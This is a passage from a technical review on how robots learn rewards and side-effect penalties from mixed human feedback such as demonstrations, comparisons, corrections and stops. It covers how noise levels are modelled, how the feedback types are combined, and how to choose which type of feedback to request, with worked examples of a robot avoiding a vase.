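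Every robot in the table takes the 4-step detour, so the error would not show up in the room where the robot learned. In a room with a 7-step detour, the robot with separate levels still takes it, while the others break the vase. If the true penalty is 10, their regret is 3. A low shared level at least leaves the robot unsure, but only because it discards most of the information in the careful comparison.

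### A robot arm taught in three ways

Jeon and colleagues demonstrate how to combine signals using a simulated robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. They use 1,371 possible sets of weights for these three features. Because the motion planner can get stuck on a suboptimal motion, they pooled the motions it found for all the sets of weights, then chose the motion from the pool that scored highest under each set.

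The designer begins with a proxy reward that weights the three features equally. These weights produce the right motion in two training environments. Many other weights do too, but in two new environments some of them bring the arm too close to the person or the table. Next, the arm shows a motion that stays inefficiently close to the table, and the person supplies a better one. This correction removes the weights that sacrificed the most efficiency to stay near the table. Finally, the person compares two motions and picks the one that puts efficiency ahead of distance to the table. All the remaining weights produce motions with the correct feature values in all four environments.

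The signals complement each other because the proxy reward rules out a large share of the weights at once, and the other two settle trade-offs that the training environments never tested. But this is an illustration with ideal answers, not an experiment on people. It also treats each signal as a hard constraint, so it uses no rationality levels, and a single wrong answer could permanently eliminate the true weights. The three signals about the vase could not be combined this way because, as constraints, they require a penalty of at least 4, at most 4 and at least 6.

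### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the noise in each signal is independent. This fails if one cause affects several signals. Suppose the person can't see the vase and demonstrates the short path five times. At $\beta=0.2$, five independent demonstrations would favour a penalty of 5 over one of 10 by 28 to 1. But the person repeated one mistake, so their combined evidence is closer to that of a single demonstration, which favours 5 by 1.9 to 1. A more accurate model would include a chance that the person can't see the vase at any point in the session, and average over that possibility once per session instead of once per demonstration.

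A designer can also create duplicates by converting one signal into many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* notes that a demonstration from a perfectly rational person implies a preference for the demonstrated trajectory over every alternative. If the person is noisy, those preferences are not independent. Suppose someone demonstrates the 4-step detour at $\beta=0.2$ when the alternatives are 20 slightly different versions of the short path. Modelled as one choice among 21 options, the demonstration favours a penalty of 10 over 5 by 2.5 to 1, but modelled as 20 separate comparisons, it favours 10 by about 810 to 1. The person acted only once, so the robot should use one factor with 21 options.

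### The choice of feedback type is evidence too

Assuming independence is reasonable when the designer chooses the type of feedback, for example by collecting demonstrations first and comparisons later. It is less reasonable when the person giving feedback can choose the type. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have pushed it has chosen not to push it, and the product rule does not account for that choice.

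Jeon and colleagues model the decision in two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback, then picks an option within that type. The value of type $i$ is the average reward that the person would get by using it, including their own errors:

$$V_i(r)=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_i}P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C}_i)\,r(\psi_i(c)),\qquad P(\text{type } i\mid r)=\frac{\exp(\beta_0 V_i(r))}{\sum_j\exp(\beta_0 V_j(r))}.$$

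The robot multiplies the probability of the feedback type by the probability of the option within it. The new level $\beta_0$ describes how well the person chooses between types, separately from how well they use each one. A person with unsteady hands gets less value from pushing, so the model assigns a higher probability to them using the switch, even if their $\beta_0$ is high.

If the person who stopped the robot before the vase could have pushed it instead, the meaning of the stop depends on what a push would have achieved. Both types of feedback include the option of leaving the robot alone, and the person's rationality is $\beta=1$ for both. The table gives the robot's probability for a penalty of 10 after it observes only the stop, starting from equal probabilities for 0, 5 and 10.

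| Effect of a push | Robot ignores the choice of type | Robot assumes $\beta_0=1$ | Robot assumes $\beta_0=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot still breaks the vase | 78% | 89% | 98% |
| The robot takes a 4-step detour | 78% | 60% | 0% |

In the first row, only stopping the robot can save the vase, so choosing to stop it suggests that the person cares a lot about the vase. In the second row, a push would have saved the vase and still let the robot reach its goal, so stopping the robot was a mistake, and a larger one if the penalty is high.

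Jeon and colleagues' simulation, in which a person can correct a robot or switch it off, has the same structure. The robot crosses a grid towards a goal, and part of the grid is lava. When every available correction goes through lava, switching the robot off is the sensible choice, and a robot that models this choice becomes more certain that lava is bad. When the lava is elsewhere, a correction is better, and the robot learns from it that the goal matters, because the person could have switched it off instead. In new environments, the robot that modelled the choice of feedback type had lower regret than one that ignored it, and its advantage grew with the person's $\beta_0$. When the person chose the type at random, the two robots did equally well, because the first one modelled the choice as random.

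A robot that wrongly assumes that the person chose the type of feedback deliberately can do much worse. In the bottom right cell of the table, the robot becomes 99% certain after an emergency stop that the penalty is 0, because at $\beta_0=10$ almost nobody who minded the vase would use the switch when a push was better. If the person used the switch only because it was closer, the robot should have assigned a probability of 78% to a penalty of 10.

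Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly between types, because regret is high in such cases. They also suggest including the person's effort in the model, which seems important for stops because pressing a button is much easier than guiding a heavy arm. A designer could subtract an effort term from each $V_i$, but would have to estimate it along with $\beta_0$. Without data on how people choose between the available types, ignoring the choice is the safer default, particularly for stops.

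### Loss weights and rationality levels

With three candidate penalties, the robot can multiply the likelihoods exactly. Larger systems represent the reward with a neural network and train it to minimise a loss, usually the sum of the negative log-likelihoods. The designer can then make one type of feedback count for less by lowering its $\beta$ or by multiplying its part of the loss by a small weight, but these have different effects.

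Suppose the true penalty is 10 and the robot sees unlimited demonstrations involving a 4-step detour, given with rationality level $\beta = 0.2$. If the robot assumes $\beta = 1$, it learns a penalty of 5.2. Only the correct value, $\beta = 0.2$, gives 10. Keeping $\beta = 1$ and giving the demonstrations a loss weight of 0.2 still yields 5.2 from them, but reduces their influence relative to other evidence, which can limit the error in the combined estimate.

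### Separate reward models joined in an ensemble

The simplest way to combine types of feedback is to train a separate reward model on each type and average the models' outputs. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* with six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar states and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. They generated all the feedback by computer, from known rewards and trained expert policies, in ten simulated environments. Each dataset contained 10,000 items of one type.

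One combined model took a plain average of the six predictions, and another gave more weight to models with less uncertainty, measured by how much several versions of the same model disagreed. The combined models matched the best single type of feedback on *HalfCheetah*, in which a two-legged simulated robot learns to run, but did no better than the average single type on *Walker2d*, a walking task. In preliminary runs on *HalfCheetah*, pairs of types beat either type alone as long as the pair didn't include corrections, the weakest type there. Adding more types therefore doesn't reliably help if some of them are poor.

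This method hardly accounts for how noisy each type of feedback is relative to the others. Metz and colleagues assume perfectly rational feedback in their baseline. They find that descriptions are more robust to noise than ratings and comparisons, but they test one type at a time and don't use the results to set the weights in the ensemble. Disagreement between versions of a model is also a poor substitute for a rationality level. It mostly reflects how much data the model was trained on, so with enough data the versions can agree closely on a wrong reward when the person giving feedback is prone to mistakes.

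Averaging also gives too much weight to uninformative feedback, even when each model assumes the correct noise level. In the vase example, a robot that learned from each signal separately, with the correct levels, would get mean penalties of 7.7 from the comparison, 3.3 from the demonstration and 8.9 from the stop. Their average is 6.6, compared with 8.4 from the product rule. The demonstration provides little information about the penalty, so its estimate mostly reflects the prior, yet it gets a third of the weight. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its standard deviation raises the average to 7.2, which is still too low.

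### One shared reward inferred from all types

Baur and colleagues avoid this by training a single reward model on every type at once. Their network takes a state and action and outputs a normal distribution over the reward, with a mean and a variance. At each training step, the method does the following:

1. It takes a batch of each type of feedback.
2. It draws rewards from the network's distributions.
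3. It computes how probable the feedback is under those rewards, using a separate likelihood for each type.
4. It adds up the negative log-likelihoods, together with a term that keeps the distributions near a prior and another that keeps the rewards consistent with a second network's estimates of long-run value.
5. It adjusts both networks to reduce the total.

The likelihood for each type of feedback accounts for its noise. Comparisons and demonstrations each have their own $\beta$, ratings have cutpoints, and stops have parameters for patience and memory. Baur and colleagues say that this removes the need to choose weights for the types by hand, which is true if the designer knows the noise parameters. The simulations used known values, such as $\beta = 5$ for comparisons and $\beta = 10$ for demonstrations in the grid worlds. The researchers suggest that a designer could infer these parameters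 along with the reward, but the scale ambiguity between reward and $\beta$ would then return unless something fixed the scale.

The published objective also departs from the product rule by averaging the log-likelihood within each type of feedback instead of summing it over all the feedback. Taken literally, this means that 64 comparisons have no more total weight in fitting the reward than one would. A designer can restore the product rule by multiplying each average by the number of items of that type.

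Baur and colleagues tested each type alone, every pair and all four types together in six simulated environments, with ten runs each. A score of 100 is about optimal and 0 is random behaviour. In their main experiment, adding a type also added data. In the grid worlds, for example, the robot with all four types had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. In a second experiment, every combination had the same total number of items, and they used a search to choose how to divide them between the types.

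| Environment | Best single type | All four types | Best single type, equal total | Best pair, equal total | All four types, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 100 | 62 | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95 | 100 | 70 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with traps | 78 | 95 | 75 | 76 | 46 |
| *Acrobot* | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *CartPole* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
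| *Lunar Lander* | 116 | 94 | 116 | 101 | 112 |

The main experiment makes a good case for using all available feedback, but a weaker one for collecting four types when people's time is limited. When the total amount of feedback was equal, the full mixture never clearly beat the best single type, and it did worse in two of the three grids. Demonstrations combined with ratings did very well in two grids, so some types complement each other. Scores in the grids vary a lot between runs, with standard errors of up to about 12 points, so small differences between them mean little.

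The case for joint inference over averaging is stronger. When Baur and colleagues trained separate models and averaged them, the result scored 94 in the sparse grid, 55 in the cliff grid, 47 in the trap grid and 60 in *Lunar Lander*. The model trained jointly on all four types of feedback scored between 94 and 100 in these environments. In the grids, it was also about 30 times as fast as a standard sampling method for computing the posterior.

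Combining types can also protect the robot when one noise level is wrong. Baur and colleagues repeated their test of wrong noise levels with all four types, corrupting one at a time. The robot kept at least 90% of its score in every grid when the corrupted type was comparisons, ratings or stops. When it was demonstrations, the robot kept only 38%, 50% or 77%, depending on the grid. One bad demonstration therefore lowered the score more than 64 bad comparisons, 64 bad ratings or 256 bad stops. A demonstration contains many actions, and the robot overestimated the level for each of them. Averaging within types may have added to the demonstration's influence. If a designer has time to calibrate only one type, these results suggest starting with demonstrations.

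### Feedback recast as orderings

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* instead turns each piece of feedback into a partial ordering of trajectories that the robot has seen. A comparison ranks one clip above another. A good demonstration ranks above the robot's own behaviour, and a demonstration of what not to do ranks below it. This avoids summing over every trajectory that the person could have shown.

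For each trajectory $\tau_i$ in ordering $j$, the method treats the ordering as a choice of $\tau_i$ over everything ranked below it:

$$P(\tau_i\mid j)=\frac{\exp(\beta_j R(\tau_i))}{\exp(\beta_j R(\tau_i))+\sum_{\tau_k<_j\tau_i}\exp(\beta_j R(\tau_k))}.$$

The likelihood is the product of these terms. Suppose someone ranks the 4-step detour above halting, which lowers the reward by 6, and halting above breaking the vase. At $\beta=1$, the probability of this ranking is $0.88\times0.98=0.86$ if the penalty is 10 and $0.67\times0.27=0.18$ if it is 5. This single ranking therefore favours the higher penalty by 4.8 to 1.

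Each ordering has its own $\beta_j$, and the paper recommends using the same value for feedback of the same type from the same source. This parameter is the right place to represent the relative noise of different feedback, but the experiments compare algorithms and mixtures of feedback, not noise levels. In training, the paper's algorithm, LEOPARD, also weights each data source by roughly how many trajectory steps its rankings involve, which accounts for the amount of feedback but not its reliability. All the demonstrations normally go into one ordering, so a designer who trusted the good demonstrations more than the bad ones would have to split them into separate orderings.

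The paper proves that if the total loss is below $\log 2$, the learned reward agrees with every ranking it was given. This guarantee rarely applies when people are noisy, because if someone gives opposite answers to the same comparison, those two answers alone add at least $2\log 2$ to the loss. The assumption that good demonstrations rank above all of the robot's behaviour also becomes false once the robot performs as well as the person.

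In simulations with 16 runs per setting, LEOPARD learned from comparisons and good demonstrations much better than two existing methods. On *Half Cheetah*, it reached a reward of 5,650, while the best alternative reached 1,540. The researchers then varied the mixture while keeping the overall amount of feedback roughly constant:

| Feedback | *Half Cheetah* | *Cliff Walking* | *Lunar Lander* | *Ant* |
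|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mixture is best everywhere. Combining comparisons with good demonstrations is a reasonable default, but its lead over good demonstrations alone on *Half Cheetah* is within experimental error. The *Cliff Walking* figures also leave out runs with extremely low rewards, including 2 of the 16 runs for this mixture. As in the equal-total experiment of Baur and colleagues, dividing a fixed amount of feedback among all the types did not give the best results.

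### Comparing human input with nearby alternatives

Mehta and Losey (2023) developed a method for people who physically guide a robot arm. The method, which first appeared in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), trains one reward model from scratch by comparing what the person did with nearby alternatives. For instance, a demonstration should score higher than slightly altered versions of itself. The designer doesn't have to specify in advance what tasks the person might want to teach.

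According to Baur and colleagues, the method adds up a loss for each type, and design choices such as sampling rates determine how much each one counts. The relative noise of the types therefore has only an indirect effect, as a loss weight would. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* criticises the method for relying on properties specific to robotics and for ignoring that a demonstration is better than most trajectories, not only those close to it.

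That second criticism matters a great deal for a penalty. If a person demonstrates the detour, small changes to it produce other detours that also avoid breaking the vase. The penalty is the same for all of them, so comparing them teaches the robot to move smoothly but nothing about the vase. The designer would need to add at least one alternative that breaks the vase.

### Adapting these methods to learn a penalty

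All four methods learn a complete reward, and their experiments mostly judge it by the behaviour it produces. Metz and colleagues found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was only weakly related to how well the robot performed. Baur and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards, ignoring overall scale. A robot could do well on either test and still learn a penalty of the wrong size relative to a step.

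To learn a penalty instead, a designer can keep the task reward fixed, train the network to output only the penalty, and use the task reward minus the penalty in every likelihood. This works for the shared reward model and for orderings, because their likelihoods can be computed for any reward function. It is harder with an ensemble that standardises each model's output before averaging, as Metz and colleagues did in their preliminary runs, because standardising removes the units needed to subtract the penalty from the task reward. Methods that pool all feedback into labels of harm severity also have to restore those units.

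Both joint methods also have settings that make a large, isolated penalty harder to learn. Baur and colleagues use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each reward, so a penalty of 10 steps is ten standard deviations from the mean. The designer should widen the prior to cover the penalties they consider plausible. LEOPARD adds a smoothness term to its loss, equal to the average squared change in reward from one step to the next. On a 10-step path, a penalty of 10 at a single step adds 22 to that term, while the same penalty spread evenly over the path adds nothing. The term therefore favors spreading the penalty for the broken vase over the whole path, and a robot with that penalty would avoid harmless floor. Applying the smoothness term only to the task reward, or dropping it, would remove this bias.

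## Choosing which kind of feedback to request

Suppose a robot thinks that two penalties are equally likely and asks a person which is right. An answer that is right 90% of the time gives the robot 0.53 bits of information on average, about 18 times as much as the 0.03 bits from an answer that is right 60% of the time. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit. So when people have time for only a few responses, a robot that can request demonstrations, comparisons or stops should consider how reliably people give each.

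### Expected information gain

A request $x$ fixes what the person responds to. For Ghosal and colleagues, it is a starting state for a demonstration, a pair of trajectories for a comparison, and a planned trajectory for a stop. The *expected information gain* of a request is the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the reward:

$$\text{gain}(x)=\sum_r P(r)\sum_c P(c\mid r,x)\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid r,x)}{P(c\mid x)}.$$

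Here $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability of response $c$, averaged over the robot's current beliefs about the reward. Jeon and colleagues propose computing the gain for each type of feedback and requesting the type with the highest gain. The calculation needs only the robot's beliefs and the choice models it already has. A demonstration request has too many possible responses to sum over, so Ghosal and colleagues estimate its gain from a small sample.

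Bıyık and colleagues write the same quantity as a difference between two entropies:

$$\text{gain}(x)=H(c\mid x)-\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(c\mid r,x)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what the person wants, which is high when the person finds the question hard. The best questions are easy for the person but have answers the robot can't predict. If the vase penalty is equally likely to be 6 or 1, a comparison with a 4-step detour has a gain of $1.00-0.40=0.60$ bits at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$ the two terms nearly cancel, and the gain is 0.011 bits.

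A robot that ignores the second term asks questions that are hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 splits the range in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart. They also prove that an older method called volume removal, which selects questions with unpredictable answers, gives the highest possible rating to a choice between two identical trajectories. In their user studies, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

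### Two uses of the rationality level

The robot uses $\beta$ both to predict how informative a response will be and to interpret the response. Suppose the person's true $\beta$ is 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, and both offer a choice between the short path and the 4-step detour. With the correct values, the robot predicts 0.011 bits from a demonstration and almost 1 bit from a comparison. If it assumes a $\beta$ of 1 for both, it predicts 0.60 bits from each and has no reason to prefer the comparison.

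If the true penalty is 6 and this robot requests a comparison, the wrong level does little harm, because the answer still makes the robot 95% sure of the true penalty instead of nearly certain. If it requests a demonstration, the person takes the short path by mistake 45% of the time. When that happens, the robot becomes 89% sure that the penalty is 1, whereas with the correct level it would be only 56% sure.

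A higher rationality level doesn't always make an answer more informative, because people's mistakes help show how large a difference in reward is. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) finds that, for some beliefs about the reward, a robot learns more from a less rational person. If the penalty is equally likely to be 6 or 20, a comparison with a 4-step detour gives 0.16 bits at $\beta=0.2$, 0.06 at $\beta=1$ and almost none at $\beta=10$, since both penalties justify the detour. If the robot asks about a 13-step detour instead, an answer at $\beta=10$ gives almost a full bit. The effect matters most when the robot can't choose its questions freely.

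Information gain can also help choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select annotators along with comparisons, but note that nobody has fully studied how well the underlying approximations work for deep networks.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grids of coloured cells, with three unknown reward weights. They let the robot make ten requests and averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations ruled out many rewards at once, but their benefit soon levelled off, while comparisons helped more slowly but for longer. A robot that could request both had lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and needed fewer requests than one limited to comparisons. It usually did best when it started with demonstrations and then fine-tuned with comparisons.

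The simulated people in this experiment never made mistakes, and the robot treated every response as a hard constraint. The selection rule also slightly disadvantaged comparisons, because it scored a comparison by the less helpful of its two answers but a demonstration by its average result.

Bıyık and colleagues also recommend starting with demonstrations, but for a different reason. If the person will provide the demonstrations anyway, these carry the same information whenever they arrive, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing them. The researchers present this as a theorem, and their proof works for a single question. For several questions, the proof assumes that picking the best next question each time gains at least as much in total as any other sequence, which isn't guaranteed. Still, in their simulations of four environments, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons,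 starting with the demonstration was consistently slightly better.

The theorem shows when to use demonstrations the robot will receive, but not whether they are worth requesting. On a simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations were hard to produce, learning was slower after three demonstrations than after one, though three were still better than none. If the robot had estimated their reliability correctly, more demonstrations should not, on average, have made it learn less, so it probably overestimated how reliable they were.

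### Why comparisons win when people are noisy

Ghosal and colleagues gave demonstrations, comparisons and stops the same rationality level and calculated the information gain of the best request of each type. Demonstrations were the most informative at high levels. Comparisons were the most informative at low levels, even though they offer only two trajectories and a person who demonstrates chooses among all possible ones.

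To explain the reversal, Ghosal and colleagues built a toy model in which most of the options give little information about the reward. In a small version of it, a cleaning robot knows that a person cares about exactly one of two rugs and wants the robot either to clean that rug or to stay off it, so there are four possible rewards. For each rug, one option cleans all of it, one avoids it completely, 20 clean part of it, and 20 mostly avoid it. An option that concerns the rug the person cares about has a reward of 3 if it does exactly what they want, 1 if it does roughly what they want, −1 if it does roughly the opposite, and −3 if it does exactly the opposite. Any option that concerns the other rug has a reward of 0.5.

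A demonstration is a choice among all 84 options. For a comparison, the robot picks two.

| Rationality level | Chance that the person demonstrates one of the four clear-cut options | Gain from a demonstration (bits) | Gain from the best comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 93% | 1.91 | 1.00 |

At low rationality levels, the person usually demonstrates one of the 80 half-measures because there are so many, and the robot learns little. A comparison between two clear-cut options removes the half-measures from the choice. At a level of 3, the person almost always demonstrates exactly what they want, so the robot learns both which rug matters and what to do with it, whereas a comparison can give at most 1 bit of information.

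With comparisons, the robot may ask about something the person doesn't care about. This can't happen in the toy model with one rug, where comparisons beat demonstrations at every finite rationality level. With many rugs, most questions about a single rug are wasted, which favours demonstrations. So the level at which demonstrations overtake comparisons depends on the task, and a designer can't copy it from the table. The toy model also treats a demonstration as a single choice, while real demonstrations contain many actions, each of which may add information.

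This weakens the case for always starting with demonstrations. The order that Jeon and colleagues found best may suit people who can demonstrate the task well, but someone who struggles with the controls could give the robot more information by answering comparisons from the start.

### Choosing with the wrong level

Ghosal and colleagues also measured how much each use of $\beta$ matters. They simulated four versions of a robot that could request any of the three types of feedback. Each version used either the correct levels or a default level to choose requests, and either the correct levels or the default to interpret responses.

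In the main test, the true rationality levels were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1. Using the true levels to choose requests made a large difference because it led the robot to ask for comparisons. Using them to interpret the responses mattered less, because the default underestimates how reliable comparisons are and underestimation did little harm in these grids.

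In the reverse situation, the true rationality levels were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default was 10. The robot using the default still mostly requested demonstrations, which were the right choice, but it treated them as far more reliable than they were. The correct levels therefore helped more with interpreting feedback than with choosing which type to request. In another test, where the default overestimated every level and comparisons were the most informative type, the correct levels helped with both.

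A designer with little time for calibration should therefore at least find out which type of feedback people give most reliably, and avoid overestimating the rationality level for that type. The robot will request that type often, so an error in its level affects most of the data. The user study by Ghosal and colleagues is consistent with this advice, since fitted levels helped most clearly when the robot could choose what to ask for.

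### What faultless feedback can settle

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares feedback types when people never err, so every response rules out some reward weights with certainty. In a small grid with two features, the researchers drew between 1 and 20 random responses of one type and measured how much of the range of possible weights remained. Demonstrations left the least for every number of responses. Each demonstration provides several constraints because it shows that every action the person took was at least as good as the alternatives, while a response of any other type provides only one. Comparisons came close to demonstrations after about 15 responses. Improved trajectories and stops levelled off with much of the range remaining.

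The paper proves that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the range most in all environments except degenerate ones where different types of feedback provide the same constraints. In the vase example, if the only sensible detour in a room adds 4 steps, any number of faultless demonstrations can show only that the penalty is at least 4. But the robot can ask people to compare routes that nobody would demonstrate, such as detours that add 5 or 7 steps. If the penalty is 6, the person prefers the 5-step detour to breaking the vase, but prefers breaking the vase to the 7-step detour, so the robot learns that the penalty is between 5 and 7.

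Stops narrow the range least in both cases. A stop compares a trajectory only with a shortened version of itself, so it gives no information about features absent from that trajectory. But stops can be more useful than comparisons when the robot requests feedback at random. In simulated grids with patches of lava, rewards learned from random stops led to lower regret in new grids than rewards learned from random comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they crossed.

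This advantage disappeared when the researchers selected the feedback carefully. Across one set of 50 lava grids, selected comparisons led to zero regret, while selected stops led to an average regret of 0.188. However, the selection method relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward, so a robot that is still learning the reward can't choose its requests this well.

The choice of environment can matter as much as the type of feedback. The paper proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough to determine the reward. For example, if every route in a room crosses the same stretch of carpet, no choice between those routes can reveal the penalty for dirtying it. Noise in the choices doesn't help either, because the penalty is the same for every route and cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. The paper's method therefore picks a set of environments that complement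 each other before it picks feedback within them. On average, it used between 4 and 12 of 50 environments, depending on the type of feedback and the kind of grid.

None of this tests the reversal that Ghosal and colleagues found at low rationality levels, because faultless feedback corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, and their results also favour demonstrations when $\beta$ is high. Comparisons do better in the paper because there are enough of them to rank every pair of trajectories, whereas Ghosal and colleagues found them better because people are noisy. The budget test also drew feedback at random, while Ghosal and colleagues used the best request of each type. The paper leaves noisy feedback to future work, so its ranking is a poor guide to what to request from people who find demonstrations difficult.

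### The cost of people's time

A demonstration usually takes longer than a comparison, and the gain per response ignores this. Ghosal and colleagues leave the cost of requests to future work. Jeon and colleagues note that it is easy to include, and Bıyık and colleagues do so by choosing the request with the highest value of

$$\text{gain}(x)-\text{cost}(x).$$

They prove that the robot should stop asking when even the best request has a negative value.

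To use this rule, the designer has to express time in bits. Suppose a comparison takes 10 seconds and gives 1.00 bit, and a demonstration takes 60 seconds and gives 1.91 bits, as in the last row of the rug table. If the designer values each second of the person's time at 0.01 bits, the net gain is 1.31 bits for the demonstration and 0.90 for the comparison, so the robot requests the demonstration. But if the person has only a few minutes, gain per second is a better measure, and the comparison's is about three times as high.

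The robot's computing time also matters. In a study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people taught a robot arm with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or more than 11 minutes in total. People preferred this system to one that learned from five demonstrations, but they didn't rate it as easier to use, and several complained about the delay.

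Information gain can also be high for questions that make no difference to the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot will only ever face 4-step detours and thinks penalties of 8 and 12 are equally likely. A reliable answer about a 10-step detour would give it one bit of information, but the robot would take the 4-step detour either way. A designer could instead rank requests by how much they are expected to reduce regret. This takes more computation, because the robot has to work out how it would plan after each possible answer.

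### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A robot can save people's time by asking about what their earlier feedback left unclear. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build on their earlier method for detecting features that a person neglected while demonstrating. The earlier method asked the person to demonstrate again, while the new one asks the person for comparisons. Before the first question, the robot adjusts its beliefs. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about features the person controlled well, discards what they suggested about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain are about them.

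In simulations with a robot arm, Merker and colleagues compared this with ordinary active learning, in which the robot keeps its original beliefs. Editing the beliefs raised the average reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and had to learn it again.

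The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. It then sets $\beta$ to zero for every other feature, both when it chooses the question and when it interprets the answer. In a study with 12 people, the edited beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward after ten questions, and the explanations made the work feel less demanding. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, and participants answered according to assigned objectives, so the study doesn't show how well the method learns people's own preferences.

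Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of 12 other people, who had guided a robot arm by hand in the earlier study. The average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, but not significantly, and the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 2.6 when the researchers left out physical demand. Comparisons may therefore be as mentally tiring as demonstrations.

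Directing people's attention to one feature for too long can make the robot's learning worse. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot that gave explanations improved at first and then got worse, because answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others. This is a particular problem when the robot needs to learn the size of a penalty. Someone who attends only to the vase will prefer any detour that spares it, however long, so the robot learns that the vase matters but not how many extra steps sparing it is worth. The robot should therefore ask the person to consider the extra steps as well as the vase.

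## Learning side-effect penalties from mixed feedback

The joint methods described earlier give each type of feedback its own likelihood. Anand and Saisubramanian's simpler method, *adaptive feedback selection*, turns every answer into a label for how much harm an action does and trains a classifier on the labels. The robot chooses where to ask for feedback and in which format. The 2024 version tests the method only in simulation. An extended version, published in February 2026 with three co-authors, adds a study with 30 people and a robot arm.

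The method suits a designer who has a task reward and needs only a penalty for side effects, because the robot starts with a complete model of its task and no knowledge of them. The method doesn't model the person's rationality level, and it assumes that any feedback the person gives is immediate and accurate.

### From answers to labels

Each action in each state gets one of three labels: no harm, mild harm or severe harm. In one test, breaking a vase on a carpet counts as mild harm and breaking one on a hard floor counts as severe.

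| Format | What the person does | Resulting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects a randomly chosen action | Accepted: none. Rejected: severe |
| Annotated approval | Also rates the harm of rejected actions | Rejected: mild or severe, as rated |
| Corrections | Watches the robot and replaces unacceptable actions | Replacement: none. All other actions in that state: severe |
| Annotated corrections | Also rates the harm of the robot's action | Robot's action: mild or severe, as rated |
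| Ranking | Picks the safer of two random actions | Picked: none. Other: severe |
| Demo-action mismatch | Demonstrates a safe action | Robot's planned action: none if it matches, severe if it differs |
| Gaze (2024 only) | Looks at the scene while the robot tracks their eyes | Outcomes in line with the average gaze: none. Others: severe |

A random forest, which combines the predictions of a set of decision trees, predicts labels for states the robot never asked about. It uses features such as whether there is a vase and whether the floor has a carpet. The robot then converts the predicted labels into penalties of 0, 5 and 10, compared with a usual penalty of 1 per step.

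The designer chooses these three numbers, and feedback never changes them. If avoiding a broken vase is worth 6 steps, a plain rejection still produces a penalty of 10, so the robot takes a 9-step detour, with a regret of 3. The designer can learn from the labels which actions are harmful, but needs another source to learn how many steps avoiding the harm is worth, such as choices about detours of known length.

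The labelling rules also introduce errors even when the person makes none. Suppose a state has four actions and one of them breaks the vase. Half of the possible pairs for a ranking contain two safe actions, and the method still labels one action in each of those pairs severe. A correction in the same state labels three actions severe, although two of them are safe. The Boltzmann model avoids this mistake in rankings because it treats a choice between two equally good actions as a coin toss.

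### Formats that sample different states

Feedback formats also differ in which states they cover. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studied this in two simulated 15-by-15 grids. In one, a robot pushes a box across floors that it can damage. In the other, a car can splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles.

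Corrections needed the fewest samples. Strict approval, in which the person rejects every harmful action, greatly reduced harm within 500 samples when a harmless route existed. When every route did some harm, strict approval performed worse because it couldn't distinguish mild harm from severe harm. Lenient approval, in which the person rejects only severely harmful actions, taught the robot nothing about mild harm. Complete demonstrations didn't always minimise harm even with more data, since they contain few examples of harmful actions and give no information about states outside the demonstrated routes.

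Saisubramanian and colleagues also mapped which states the questions covered. In the driving grid, formats that picked states at random covered more of the grid than those that followed trajectories. But a robot that explored by itself and received the penalties directly learned enough to avoid most harm even though it stayed mostly near its usual route, because the states near that route were the ones that mattered for its task.

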